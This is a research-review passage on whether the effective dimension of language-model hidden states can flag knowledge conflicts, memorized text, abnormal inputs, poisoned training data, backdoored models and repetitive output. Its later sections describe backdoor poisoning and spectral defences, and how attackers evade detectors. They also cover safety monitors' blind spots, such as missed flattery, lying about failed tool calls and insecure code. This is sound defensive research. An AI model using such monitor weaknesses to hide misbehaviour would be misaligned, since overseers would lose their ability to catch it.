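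The unevenness of the coordinates may also depend on how the model resolves a conflict. An earlier study of Llama-3 8B, *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024), looked only at prompts whose evidence contradicted the model's stored answer. In layers 20 to 30, the coordinates were more uneven when the model followed the evidence than when it kept to its stored answer. Two sets of equally contradictory prompts could therefore differ in unevenness if the model followed the evidence more often in one of them.

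*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* studies contradictions between pieces of evidence within a prompt and measures effective rank across prompts. In Llama-3.1 8B, effective rank varies with the type of conflict. Temporal conflicts, where statements hold at different times, have a low effective rank, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that conflict adds dimensions. The order of the types by effective rank is similar in GPT-OSS-20B, a model from another family. However, the types come from different source collections and contain different amounts of evidence, with an average of 2.3 pieces per prompt for temporal conflicts and 5.7 for conflicts between lines of reasoning. The differences in effective rank may partly reflect these differences between the prompts.

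### How many directions does a conflict use?

Most research on knowledge conflict examines where the conflict shows up in a model and how to change the outcome, but doesn't measure dimension. Zhao and colleagues trained a probe on hidden states near layer 14 that told contradictory evidence from supporting evidence with about 90% accuracy, while probes on early layers did no better than chance. Such probes may still learn features specific to one kind of data. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found that probes for conflicts in programming tasks worked very well on those tasks but tended to generalize poorly to other domains.

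*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026), which studies models that operate a computer's graphical interface, comes closest to counting conflict directions. It takes the differences between hidden states for feasible and conflicting instructions, and reports how much of their variance the first principal component explains. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the highest share in any layer was 55% for instructions that contradict themselves and 73% for instructions that don't fit what is on the screen. If one component explains a share p of the variance, the participation ratio can't exceed 1/p², so in those layers the differences had a participation ratio of at most 3.3 and 1.9, respectively. A conflict that adds so few directions might be hard to detect against the ordinary variation between texts.

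Steering experiments also suggest a small number of dimensions. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, separately averaged the hidden states for questions alone and for the same questions after a contradictory passage, then used the difference between the averages as a direction. Adding a multiple of it to one hidden state made four models rely more on stored knowledge, and subtracting it made them rely more on the passage. On one set of questions, the share of answers from stored knowledge rose from 34% to 57% in Llama-3.1 8B and from 33% to 81% in Gemma-2 9B. One direction is therefore enough to influence the choice, but conflict could still occupy more than one, because a difference between two averages is always a single direction.

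Another intervention found a weaker form of orthogonality than the D-Score's proof requires. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, studied a system in which a second network turns a text into temporary changes to a model's weights. They used it to introduce false facts and split the resulting shift in the last prompt token's hidden state into a part along the original hidden state and a part orthogonal to it. Adding only the orthogonal part made the false answer much more likely, while adding only the other part had little effect at nearly all layers. The proof requires the conflict to be orthogonal to all the directions that other tokens use, and to the token patterns as well. Because a hidden state has thousands of coordinates, a shift can be orthogonal to one vector and still lie entirely within those directions.

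Competition inside a model could even reduce dimension. Two independent features with equal variance have a participation ratio of 2, but if they are perfectly opposed, all the points lie on a line and the ratio is 1. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, split the hidden states of Gemma-2 2B into thousands of features and found more strongly opposed pairs in two layers when the model's answers were uncertain. In an opposed pair, one feature tends to be weak when the other is strong. A score based on the active features predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the probability of the model's top token.

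The layer also matters when stored facts conflict. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained GPT-2 XL on biographies that gave some fictional people two different universities or employers. They decoded a provisional prediction at each layer and compared it with that of a model trained without the contradictions. Uncertainty fell equally in both models until layer 40 of 48, then rose only in the one with conflicting facts. A dimension score taken from a middle layer would probably miss such a conflict. Across four models, replacing the output of one late attention layer with that of the consistent model changed the answer in 21 to 67% of artificial conflicts, but at best in 14 to 43% of real ones. They found no single circuit that handles conflict in general, which makes a common geometric signature less likely.

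*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested prompts whose system and user instructions conflicted. Llama-3.1 8B usually followed the user, but its hidden states linearly encoded which instructions it would follow, and steering them raised compliance with the system from 13% to 53% on four kinds of conflict. No published study appears to have measured whether such conflicts change the effective dimension of a prompt's hidden states. Nor does any appear to have compared the hidden-state spectrum of a single text with and without a claim that contradicts the model's stored knowledge, while keeping the rest of the text and its length the same.

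## Is memorized content lower-dimensional?

The answer depends on which points are measured. Language models seem to memorize low-dimensional texts more easily, and image generators have few dimensions around the images they copy. But across a whole collection of texts, the dimension of a model's hidden states tends to rise when the model memorizes and fall when it generalizes to cases outside its training data. No published dimension score appears to detect from hidden states that a language model is reciting a particular text.

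### Are low-dimensional texts easier to memorize?

Stefan Arnold tested whether memorized content is lower-dimensional in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, using GPT-Neo models with about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters. Arnold took 1,000 passages of 150 tokens from the models' training data, gave each model the beginning of a passage, and counted the passage as memorized if the model continued it word for word. Arnold estimated each passage's dimension by applying TwoNN to its tokens' vectors from BERT, an older and separate model. The study therefore measures a property of the input text, not of the hidden states of the models that memorize it.

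The relationship depended on how often a passage occurred in the training data:

| Copies in the training data | Larger models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Less memorization at higher dimension | Less memorization at higher dimension |
| 10 to 100 | Same trend, but weaker | Slightly more memorization at higher dimension |
| 100 to 1,000 | Almost no relationship | Almost no relationship |

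Arnold suggests that small models memorize complex passages because they can't compress them. The individual estimates are probably noisy, since 150 tokens is far below the 500 or so that Viswanathan and colleagues consider necessary.

Boilerplate could also explain the main trend. In Arnold's examples, a website's privacy policy has a dimension of 2.08, and a travel description of a lakeside town has a dimension of 9.07. The web contains many privacy policies with nearly the same wording, but Arnold counted only exact copies, and acknowledges that near-copies account for most memorized content in large collections. A policy with fewer than ten exact copies could have thousands of near-copies. The model might then reproduce the policy because its wording is common, and the low dimension would be another result of the same formulaic writing. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes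 research in which models pieced memories together from partly overlapping passages, which makes this explanation more plausible.

A model can also reproduce a training text without having memorized it, if the text is predictable enough. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, distinguish memorization from predictability using an artificial language of 60 words. They calculate that a model with perfect knowledge of the grammar and no memory of particular strings would need 20.93 bits to encode each six-word string. A model that needs fewer bits for its training strings must have memorized something about them. Their largest model eventually fell below this limit on training strings and became worse at predicting unseen ones. Nobody can calculate such a limit for a privacy policy, but a partial substitute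 would be to compare passages that are equally predictable to a model trained without them.

### When an image generator has too few dimensions

In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, Ross, Kamkari and colleagues measure the dimension of a model's outputs. They mostly study diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The local dimension at an image is the number of independent ways the image could change slightly and still be something the model would produce.

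Suppose a prompt makes a model produce the same training photograph every time. The output doesn't vary, so its local dimension is zero. If only the brightness of the sky varies, the dimension is one, although the rest of the photograph is still a copy. *Losing dimensions* (2024) proposes that diffusion models pass through intermediate stages like this as they memorize, fixing the most prominent features before the finer details.

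A simple image can have a low dimension without any copying. If the prompt asks for a white disc on a black background, only the disc's horizontal position, vertical position and size can vary, so even a perfect model has a local dimension of three. A street scene might realistically vary in 200 ways, and a model that has copied the layout of one training photograph might still vary ten of them. A test that treats any dimension below five as a sign of memorization would wrongly flag the disc and miss the copied street scene.

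Ross and colleagues therefore compare the model's dimension with that of the true distribution behind the training data. They call memorization overfitting-driven if the model's dimension is lower, as with the street, and data-driven if both are low. For example, even a perfect model would produce only a narrow range of images for a prompt that names Hokusai's print "The Great Wave off Kanagawa", but a company might still not want its product to reproduce the picture. Better training can prevent overfitting-driven memorization, but preventing the data-driven kind requires changing the training data or how the model generates images.

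They estimate the model's dimension from the directions in which a diffusion model moves slightly noisy images to make them realistic. Close to the surface of realistic images, these directions are perpendicular to it. The dimension of the surface is the total number of coordinates minus the number of independent perpendicular directions. This calculation is too slow for large models, so they use a faster estimate for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

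### Separating copies from simple images

Ross and colleagues first tested two models trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. They generated 50,000 images with each model, searched for the closest training images, and labelled the likely matches by hand as exact copies, partial copies or neither. Copies generally had a lower dimension than other images, but the groups overlapped. Some very simple images that were not copies had among the lowest dimensions.

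The estimated true dimension was low around the training images that the models reproduced exactly, which suggests data-driven memorization. Around the training images that they copied only in part, it was similar to that of images they had not copied, so overfitting was the more likely cause. To correct for simplicity, Ross and colleagues divided the model's dimension by the image's size as a compressed PNG, since simple images compress well. This slightly improved the separation between copied and uncopied images.

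A test on Stable Diffusion compared 86 known memorized images with about 4,250 others. The memorized images had lower dimensions. Simplicity doesn't seem to explain the difference, because cartoon creatures from a video game had smaller compressed files than the memorized images but consistently higher dimensions. The test could not separate the two kinds of memorization, because no estimate of the true dimension works at this scale.

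Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, object that the number of dimensions doesn't show where an image can vary. For example, two images of 64 by 64 pixels could both have 64 dimensions, but one might vary in shape, pose and lighting across the whole scene, while the other might vary only within a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, with the remaining 4,032 pixels copied from a training image.

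They instead measure curvature, which is how sharply the model's probability falls when a given pixel changes. A pixel with little freedom to vary has high curvature, whether it belongs to a copied image or to a black background that the prompt requested. To remove the second case, Kim and Lee subtract the curvature of a model that fits the data less closely, such as the same model without the prompt. This baseline substitutes for the unknown true distribution.

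The table shows how well scores averaged over the whole image distinguished prompts that produce copies from other prompts. The "denoising difference" compares the directions in which the model moves a noisy image with and without the prompt.

| Score | AUROC, version 1.4 | Copies caught at 1% false alarms, version 1.4 | AUROC, version 2.1 | Copies caught at 1% false alarms, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
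| Curvature | 0.861 | 8.2% | 0.775 | 0% |
| Curvature minus baseline | 0.997 | 98.2% | 0.995 | 95.0% |
| Denoising difference | 0.997 | 98.2% | 0.997 | 96.8% |

Subtracting the baseline turns a nearly useless detector into a very good one. The results for version 2.1 may not generalize, because about 85% of its memorized prompts begin with "Shaw Floors", the name of a flooring company. The denoising difference is also a variant of a detector that is older than the geometric theory and doesn't require estimating a dimension. Ross and colleagues found that the older detector seemed to give the strongest signal in their test, although it needs the image's caption and their dimension estimate does not. So far, the geometric theory has been more useful for explaining why this detector works than for improving on it.

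Ross and colleagues note that their framework doesn't directly apply to language, because text consists of discrete tokens that can't change by a tiny amount. The nearest equivalent would be the spread among several sampled continuations. That spread is also small when a model gives the only sensible answer every time, so a small spread alone would not identify memorization.

### Why hidden states can show the opposite pattern

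Ruppik and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, estimated the dimension of hidden states while models were training. In their experiments on dialogue, they pooled 60,000 last-layer hidden states from up to 7,000 texts, applied TwoNN to the 128 nearest neighbours of each state, and averaged the results to get one number for a model and a data set.

One experiment studied grokking, where a model fits its training examples early but starts to generalize only after much more training. The team trained tiny two-layer models to add numbers modulo 197 (155 + 88 gives 46, because sums wrap around at 197). All the models soon solved their training examples almost perfectly. Those trained on only 10% or 15% of the possible sums had not learned to solve the rest after 60,000 steps, and their local dimension rose and then stayed roughly level. In the runs that generalized, the dimension also rose at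 first, but it dropped when accuracy on unseen sums began to improve. The dimension was measured only on training examples, so the drop could be used to detect generalization without a separate test set. But it coincided with the improvement, so the result is better evidence that the drop can detect grokking than that it can predict it.

A second experiment trained a BERT-based classifier to recognize emotions in dialogue. Its mean local dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 after one pass through the data, then rose to about 8 over further passes. Meanwhile, its loss on unseen examples rose substantially, a standard sign of overfitting. But a performance average that weighted all emotions equally improved for about three passes, while one that gave common emotions more weight fell after the second. Ruppik and colleagues suggest that the model may have been memorizing rare cases.

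Memorization was therefore associated with a higher dimension here, but with a lower one in the image generators. Both can be true of the same model. If a model stores 1,000 sums as unrelated facts, their hidden states may spread across many directions, even though each prompt has only one possible answer. A model that has learned to add could arrange the sums by their results, which would take fewer directions.

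In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) also found that memorization coincided with high dimension. They took the last token's hidden state from each of many texts and computed effective rank from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. In the OLMo and Pythia models, effective rank collapsed early, grew two- to threefold, then shrank. In the Pythia models, memorization peaked towards the end of the growth, while answers to trivia questions improved mainly as the rank shrank.

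Li and colleagues define memorization as agreement with the frequencies of word sequences in the training data. They compared each model's probabilities with those from a table that predicts the next token from the longest matching sequence in the data. In the trivia questions they used, about 89% of these matches were five tokens or shorter. The result therefore applies to common phrases and gives little information about whether a model can recite a whole document. Many other properties of a model also change during training, so the timing alone doesn't show that memorization caused the expansion.

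### How duplicates distort the estimate

Duplicates can create a link between low dimension and memorization without any change in how a model represents the text. Repeating a text in the training data makes the model more likely to memorize it, and repeated points in a data set lower neighbour-based estimates of its dimension.

An exact duplicate is at distance zero from its copy, so computing TwoNN's ratio of distances would require dividing by zero. The Levina–Bickel estimate for that point becomes zero, because the logarithm in its denominator is infinite. An estimate of zero is meaningful in the image framework, where Ross and colleagues prove that if random draws from the true distribution can produce exact duplicates, those duplicates lie at points where the true dimension is zero. In a pool of hidden states, an estimate of zero may show only that the pool contains copies.

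Near-duplicates are harder to notice because the formula still gives a finite result. TwoNN can also estimate dimension by dividing the number of points by the sum of the logarithms of their distance ratios. In ten dimensions the logarithm averages 0.1, so 100 ordinary points give an estimate of about 10. If six of those points form three pairs of near-duplicates, with each point's first neighbour at distance 0.01 and its second at distance 2, their logarithms are each about 5.3 and the estimate falls to 2.4. Discarding the largest 10% of the ratios would remove these six points, but it would not remove all the near-duplicates if they made up a fifth of the points.

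Boilerplate easily produces identical or nearly identical hidden states. In a model that reads from left to right, two texts that open with the same legal notice have identical hidden states throughout the notice. Ruppik and colleagues remove duplicate hidden states before estimating the dimension, but this leaves in the near-duplicates from slightly reworded notices. Repeated phrases within a single text may also produce near-duplicates, since their tokens tend to have similar vectors.

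### Can hidden states reveal that a model is reciting a text?

In the training experiments, a fall in local dimension shows that a model has adapted to a type of text, but not that it has memorized a particular example. When Ruppik and colleagues trained RoBERTa further on a set of dialogues, its local dimension fell clearly for that kind of dialogue but hardly changed for Wikipedia or Reddit. The fall was just as visible in dialogues they had kept out of training. They leave open how far dimension can identify a model's training data.

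Probes can detect recall from hidden states, but they need labelled examples. Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, paired 100 texts that Pythia 1B had memorized, such as speeches and Bible passages, with similar texts that it had not. One neuron's activation separated the two groups well enough that Slonski used it to label two million more tokens. Probes trained on these labels reached 99.9% accuracy. That figure partly measures agreement with the neuron, but accuracy was also close to 100% on the matched texts.

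Boilerplate and repetition affected these probes too. Slonski examined 1,000 sequences that the probe marked as memorized although the model predicted them poorly. Most were memorized templates with a few details changed, but 18% were disclaimers or phrases such as "Click here to", which Slonski does not consider truly memorized. When a memorized speech followed five exact copies of itself, the model could copy it from the prompt instead of recalling it. The speech's memorization score in a late layer fell from 98.6 to 40.8 out of 100, while its score on a separate repetition probe rose to 100.

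Later work shows how much the choice of comparison texts matters. As a control, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) measures how well a probe can tell two sets of texts apart for reasons unrelated to memorization. The control scored about 0.7 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in Mistral-7B, though the memorization probe still beat it. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could tell if a text had been in the training data, rather than whether the model could recite it. The best AUROC was 0.78 on a dataset that separated the two groups of texts by date, but only 0.55 and 0.61 on two datasets from another model's later training.

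The signal that probes use may also occupy too few directions to affect a measure of spread. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), eight trained directions were enough to separate memorized sequences from others with an AUROC of 0.81 in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.93 in Llama-3.2-1B. Both models' hidden states have more than a thousand coordinates, so a change along eight directions could leave the effective dimension almost unchanged.

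## Can dimension flag abnormal inputs and tampered models?

Dimension scores can help flag abnormal inputs, but the published detectors that work well feed these scores to a classifier trained on labelled examples. Detectors that don't use labels usually measure the distance between a new hidden state and the average of normal ones, and no published comparison on language models appears to show that dimension does better. Poisoned training data can produce one unusually strong direction that shows clearly in the spectrum and tends to lower the dimension.

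### Altered images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed detecting adversarial images by their local intrinsic dimension. They reasoned that normal images lie near a surface with few dimensions, while an attack can change every pixel and usually pushes the image slightly off that surface. The attacked image's nearest neighbours then come from several surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one of them.

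For each test image, the detector found the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a batch of 100 normal images and computed the Levina–Bickel estimate at every layer. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, combined the estimates from all the layers. It learned from altered images, normal images and images with random noise, so the detector needed labelled attacks even though the individual estimates did not.

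The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to nearly 1 across five attacks and three image collections. In all 15 cases it beat detectors based on the density of neighbours or on the model's uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, a version trained only on the simplest attack still reached 0.82 to 0.93 on the other four. But soon afterwards, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found the detector much less effective in other attack settings. They also noted that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had shown that attackers could evade the detector.

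Ma and colleagues illustrate their idea with two points in a plane. Both have 50 neighbours at the same average distance, but the estimated dimension is 4.36 around one and 1.53 around the other. A plane has only two dimensions, so 4.36 cannot be the dimension of a surface in it. The estimate is high because that point's neighbours lie at similar distances from it. The same effect could give an unusual answer a high score in hallucination detection.

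### Distance from normal hidden states

The standard label-free rival is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a hidden state h lies from the mean μ of normal hidden states, relative to their covariance matrix C:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)

Another way to compute D² is to square the displacement from the mean along each principal component, divide each square by the variance along that component, and add the results. For the box with variances 8, 1 and 1, a displacement of 4 along the first component gives D² = 16/8 = 2. The same displacement along the second gives D² = 16/1 = 16.

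*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) points out that Mahalanobis distance, because it divides by variance, gives the most weight to directions in which normal inputs hardly vary. Those directions barely affect the participation ratio, which depends mainly on the largest eigenvalues, but they may be the important ones. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how the last token's hidden state changes from layer to layer, and reports that the most informative anomalies appear in low-variance dimensions.

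Local dimension can also flag abnormal points that Mahalanobis distance misses. Suppose 1,000 normal points lie at random positions on a circle of radius 10 in a plane, and a new point falls at the centre. The new point is abnormal because it is off the circle, but it is close to the mean of the normal points, so its Mahalanobis distance is almost zero. Its neighbours are all exactly 10 units away, so the Levina–Bickel estimate of its local dimension is infinite, compared with about 1 for a typical point on the circle.

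In the reverse case, the normal points form a dense round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, plus a few stragglers. A new point 6 units from the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of 6, so it is clearly abnormal. Its four nearest neighbours are stragglers at distances 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0, which give an estimated dimension of about 2.5. A point in the middle of the cloud with neighbours at 0.010, 0.014, 0.017 and 0.020 has the same estimate, because the formula uses only the ratios between distances. Local dimension can therefore miss an outlier that has a few other outliers around it.

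Distance can also fail if a detector first averages the hidden states of a text's tokens. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives a toy case in which normal and abnormal texts have the same average, so the Mahalanobis distance can't separate them. The effective dimension of the hidden states within each text might still separate them. If a normal text has tokens at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and an abnormal one also has tokens at (0, 1) and (0, −1), both averages are zero, but the participation ratio is 1 for the normal text and 2 for the abnormal one.

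### EigenTrack and unfamiliar text

Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, designed a detector that follows the spectrum while a model writes. It works in four steps.

1. At each new token, join the hidden states from several layers into one long vector. Stack the vectors of the most recent tokens into an activation matrix, and move this window forward as the text grows. Windows of 25 to 50 tokens gave the best balance of accuracy and speed.

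2. Compute the eigenvalues from the singular values of the uncentred matrix.

3. Summarize the eigenvalues in 22 numbers. These include the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them, their entropy (the logarithm of the effective rank) and how far the spectrum differs from that of random data.

4. Feed the successive summaries to a recurrent classifier, a small network that keeps a memory of earlier windows, and train it to separate normal from abnormal text.

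The random baseline in step 3 comes from the Marchenko–Pastur law. Under this law, if N random vectors have d independent coordinates of variance σ², the non-zero eigenvalues of their covariance matrix fall between σ²(1 − √q)² and σ²(1 + √q)², where q = d/N. With 50 tokens, 4,096 coordinates and a variance of 1, the range is about 65 to 101. This spectrum is nearly flat, with a participation ratio of about 49 out of a possible 50.

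Ettori and colleagues expect ordinary text to produce a few eigenvalues far above this range. They expect abnormal text to produce eigenvalues closer to the random pattern, and so to have a higher effective dimension.

One test of the detector on unfamiliar inputs used everyday web questions as normal text and questions about European law as abnormal text. The AUROC ranged from 0.855 to 0.958 across seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. But the classifier was trained on labelled examples of both kinds, so it could have learned what distinguishes legal questions from everyday ones. The result doesn't show that it would recognize a third kind of text as unfamiliar, and the comparison didn't control for text length.

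Simpler scores without such training came close. For the LLaMa model with 7 billion parameters, EigenTrack reached 0.924 and a score based on cosine distance reached 0.920. The gap was larger for the 1-billion-parameter model, where EigenTrack reached 0.855 and cosine distance 0.819. Ettori and colleagues also trained classifiers on every set of three spectral features. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the best set reached 0.807, well below cosine distance. A single dimension score, used alone and without a classifier, would probably do no better.

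### Distance scores on recent language models

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test of label-free scores on hidden states. They fitted each score to about 206,000 safe examples per model, using the hidden state of the last token in the model's response. The abnormal cases were toxic language, requests for harmful content, and prompts written to defeat safety training.

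Across five models with 8 to 26 billion parameters, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.893, the best of the new methods averaged 0.909, and a probe trained on unsafe examples averaged 0.986. The difference matters more at a practical threshold, such as one that wrongly flags 5% of safe cases. At that threshold, the Mahalanobis distance caught 41 to 64% of the unsafe cases, depending on the model, and the probe caught more than 90%.

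Dimension explains why these scores work, but it is not itself the score used to flag inputs. Chen, Kur and colleagues converted the hidden states into thousands of features, few of which are active at once, and clustered similar safe inputs. They then counted the components needed for 90% of the variance in each cluster. The median count was between 17.5 and 40.5 in the five models they report. Since safe inputs of a given kind vary in so few directions, a detector can learn what is normal from a limited number of examples.

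Unfamiliar but harmless text is a serious problem for all such scores. When Chen, Kur and colleagues added two new kinds of harmless text to the normal cases, the AUROC of one of their own methods fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across six models. In three of the models it was below 0.5, which means the method usually ranked unsafe cases as less abnormal than safe ones.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, found the same problem when they added the Mahalanobis distance to a trained safety classifier. They tested seven kinds of misbehaviour that were missing from the training data, such as extreme flattery and lying about failed software calls. At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, adding the distance raised the average share of misbehaviour caught from 38.8% to 44.8%. It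 helped most with prompts that defeat safety training (46% to 65%) and hardly at all with insecure code (zero to 2%).

The combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the classifier alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the normal examples cut the monitor's false-alarm rate on them to 7.6% without reducing the share of misbehaviour caught. So an operator can correct this kind of false alarm with a few examples, but only after noticing it and confirming that the text is harmless.

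In robotics, *VLA-FAIL* (2026) compared the Mahalanobis distance with two more elaborate scores for detecting failed tasks, and recommends the distance as a default because it is simple and needs no extra training. Neither comparison included a dimension score, so they can't show whether dimension would add anything to distance.

### Poisoned training data

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data, for example by adding pictures of cars that carry a small mark and are labeled "cat". In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) showed how to find such pictures from the trained model's hidden states.

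One method for removing poisoned images from a training set takes all the images with one label, centres their hidden states and finds the direction of greatest variance. It scores each image by its squared position along that direction, removes the images with the highest scores and trains the model again. The method doesn't require knowing which images are poisoned, but it requires the training data and an upper limit on how many could be.

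The method works because the poisoned images have a different mean from the clean ones, which adds variance along the line between the two means. In the example with cars and cats, adding the poisoned images raised the largest value in the spectrum by 85%, the second by 16% and the third by 4%. In 14 of the 16 settings in the main results, at most 10 of the 250 or 500 poisoned images remained after removal. In the worst case 57 remained, but retraining still cut the backdoor's success rate from 74% to 2%.

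Poisoned images can raise or lower the participation ratio, depending on how much variance they add in a new direction. Suppose clean hidden states have a variance of 1 in each of 20 directions, which gives a ratio of 20. One tenth of the images are poisoned, and their hidden states have the same spread but a mean shifted by a distance s along a 21st direction. This adds a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × s² in that direction. If s is 3.3, the added variance is about 1 and the ratio rises to 21. If s is 10, the added variance is 9 and the ratio falls to 8.3.

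Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate the two groups if s² is at least 6 times the variance divided by the poisoned share, which here means an s of about 7.7 or more. Poisoning this strong lowers the dimension in this example, while weaker poisoning can raise it, so a monitor that flags only high dimension would miss the clearest cases.

Spectral signatures are not a general defence. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that the method found no poisoned images in most of the paper's tests. Researchers still study the method, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code.

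Recent work on tampered language models also looks for a displacement in activations rather than a change in dimension. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested eight models with backdoors and ranked groups of prompts by differences in activations. The group with the trigger stood out in all eight, by 7 to 205 standard deviations. But *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that an attacker who controls the training can defeat detectors that rely on hidden states. This would presumably apply to dimension scores too.

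### Repetitive and degenerate output

A model can also fail by repeating itself or drifting into incoherent text. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, measure these failures with a dimension computed from output probabilities, not hidden states. At each position in a text, they list the log probability the model gives each possible next token. When two positions have similar lists, the model expects similar continuations.

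The correlation dimension describes how fast the number of similar pairs grows as the definition of "similar" loosens. For small ε, the share of pairs less than a distance ε apart, S(ε), grows in proportion to εᵈ, where d is the dimension. If doubling ε produces 64 times as many pairs within ε of each other, the dimension is 6, because 2⁶ = 64.

Encyclopedia articles had an average dimension of 6.27, compared with 1.83 for explicitly repetitive texts. The measure reflects more than the number of repeated words. Du and Tanaka-Ishii rewrote ten Japanese novels in a purely phonetic script, which has far fewer distinct characters. A standard count of repeated pairs rose from 0.60 to 0.78, but the dimension hardly changed (6.44 and 6.57).

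They also compared normal and deliberately bad answers to 20 generic questions. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how poorly the model predicts the text.

| Answers | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |

All three kinds of bad answer have a lower average dimension than normal answers, while average perplexity is lower for two and higher for the third. These averages don't show how often a threshold would classify a single answer correctly. The right threshold also depends on the type of text. Program code has a dimension of about 5, so a threshold of 5.5 chosen for encyclopedia articles would flag ordinary code. A low-dimension threshold would also miss some nonsense, since randomly shuffled text typically has a dimension above ten.

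## How much of the number comes from text length, sample size and a few large coordinates?

When the points are the tokens of a short text, the number of tokens can account for most of the participation ratio. Length also distorts tests of hallucination detectors, because longer answers are more often wrong and some labelling methods exaggerate this link. In tests on small models that controlled for length, one hidden-state score still had AUROCs of about 0.6 to 0.7. A few very large activations can also push effective rank towards one, whatever the text contains.

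### Why more tokens give a higher dimension

No spectral count can exceed the number of tokens, and the counts come very close to this limit if the hidden states have nothing in common.

The participation ratio (PR) shows why. If all the hidden states have the same length and the matrix is not centred, then

1/PR = the average squared cosine similarity over all pairs of hidden states

where each hidden state is also paired with itself. With n hidden states there are n² pairs, and n of them are self-pairs with a squared cosine of 1, which contribute 1/n to the average. Two different random vectors with d coordinates have an average squared cosine of 1/d. The overall average is therefore close to 1/n + 1/d, which gives

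PR ≈ dn/(d + n)

With 4,096 coordinates, 10 random hidden states have a participation ratio of about 10, and 40 have a ratio of about 40. Centring the states lowers each ratio by about one.

Real hidden states resemble each other more than random vectors do, which keeps them further below the limit but doesn't remove the bias. For points drawn from a source with a true participation ratio of D, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

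1/(measured PR) ≈ 1/n + 1/d + 1/D

They compare the approximation to the formula for electrical resistors in parallel, in which the smallest value has the most effect. The table applies it to hidden states with 4,096 coordinates. The approximation is meant for large values, so the small values in the table are only a guide.

| Number of points | True dimension 5 | True dimension 20 | Random vectors |
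|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 4.4 | 13.3 | 39.6 |
| 400 | 4.9 | 19.0 | 364 |

A 40-token answer would therefore score twice as high as a 10-token answer, even if both came from a source with a true dimension of 20. Dividing by the number of tokens overcorrects, giving 0.67 for the short answer and 0.33 for the long one. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) reports the same problem with a spectral feature in GPT-2. The feature's correlation with length was 0.78 before it was divided by the square root of the length and −0.61 after.

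The Hidden Score from LLM-Check measures average log-volume, so the limit on rank doesn't apply to it directly, but it also changes with text length. The determinant of a table of dot products is the product of each token's squared distance from the space spanned by the tokens before it, and the Hidden Score is the average logarithm of these squared distances. As a text gets longer, the earlier tokens span more directions, so the squared distance for each new token tends to be smaller. Suppose it is 100 for each of the first 20 tokens and 1 for each later token. The score is 4.6 for a text of 20 tokens and 2.3 for a text of 40. Dahlem and colleagues, who describe the score with a centring step, find a further term that scales with ln(n − 1), where n is the number of tokens, and changes by about 1.5 between 10 and 40 tokens.

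EigenTrack compares the spectrum of recent tokens with that of random data, and this baseline also depends on the number of tokens. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, shortening the window from 50 tokens to 25 raises the range of the random eigenvalues from 65–101 to about 139–190.

Methods that keep one hidden state from each of ten sampled answers avoid the mechanical effect of length, because their matrix always has ten rows. Length can still affect the score because one-word answers often repeat, and identical answers have identical vectors. Long answers rarely match word for word, so a question that calls for a long answer may get a higher score even if the model is equally certain.

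### Removing the sample-size bias

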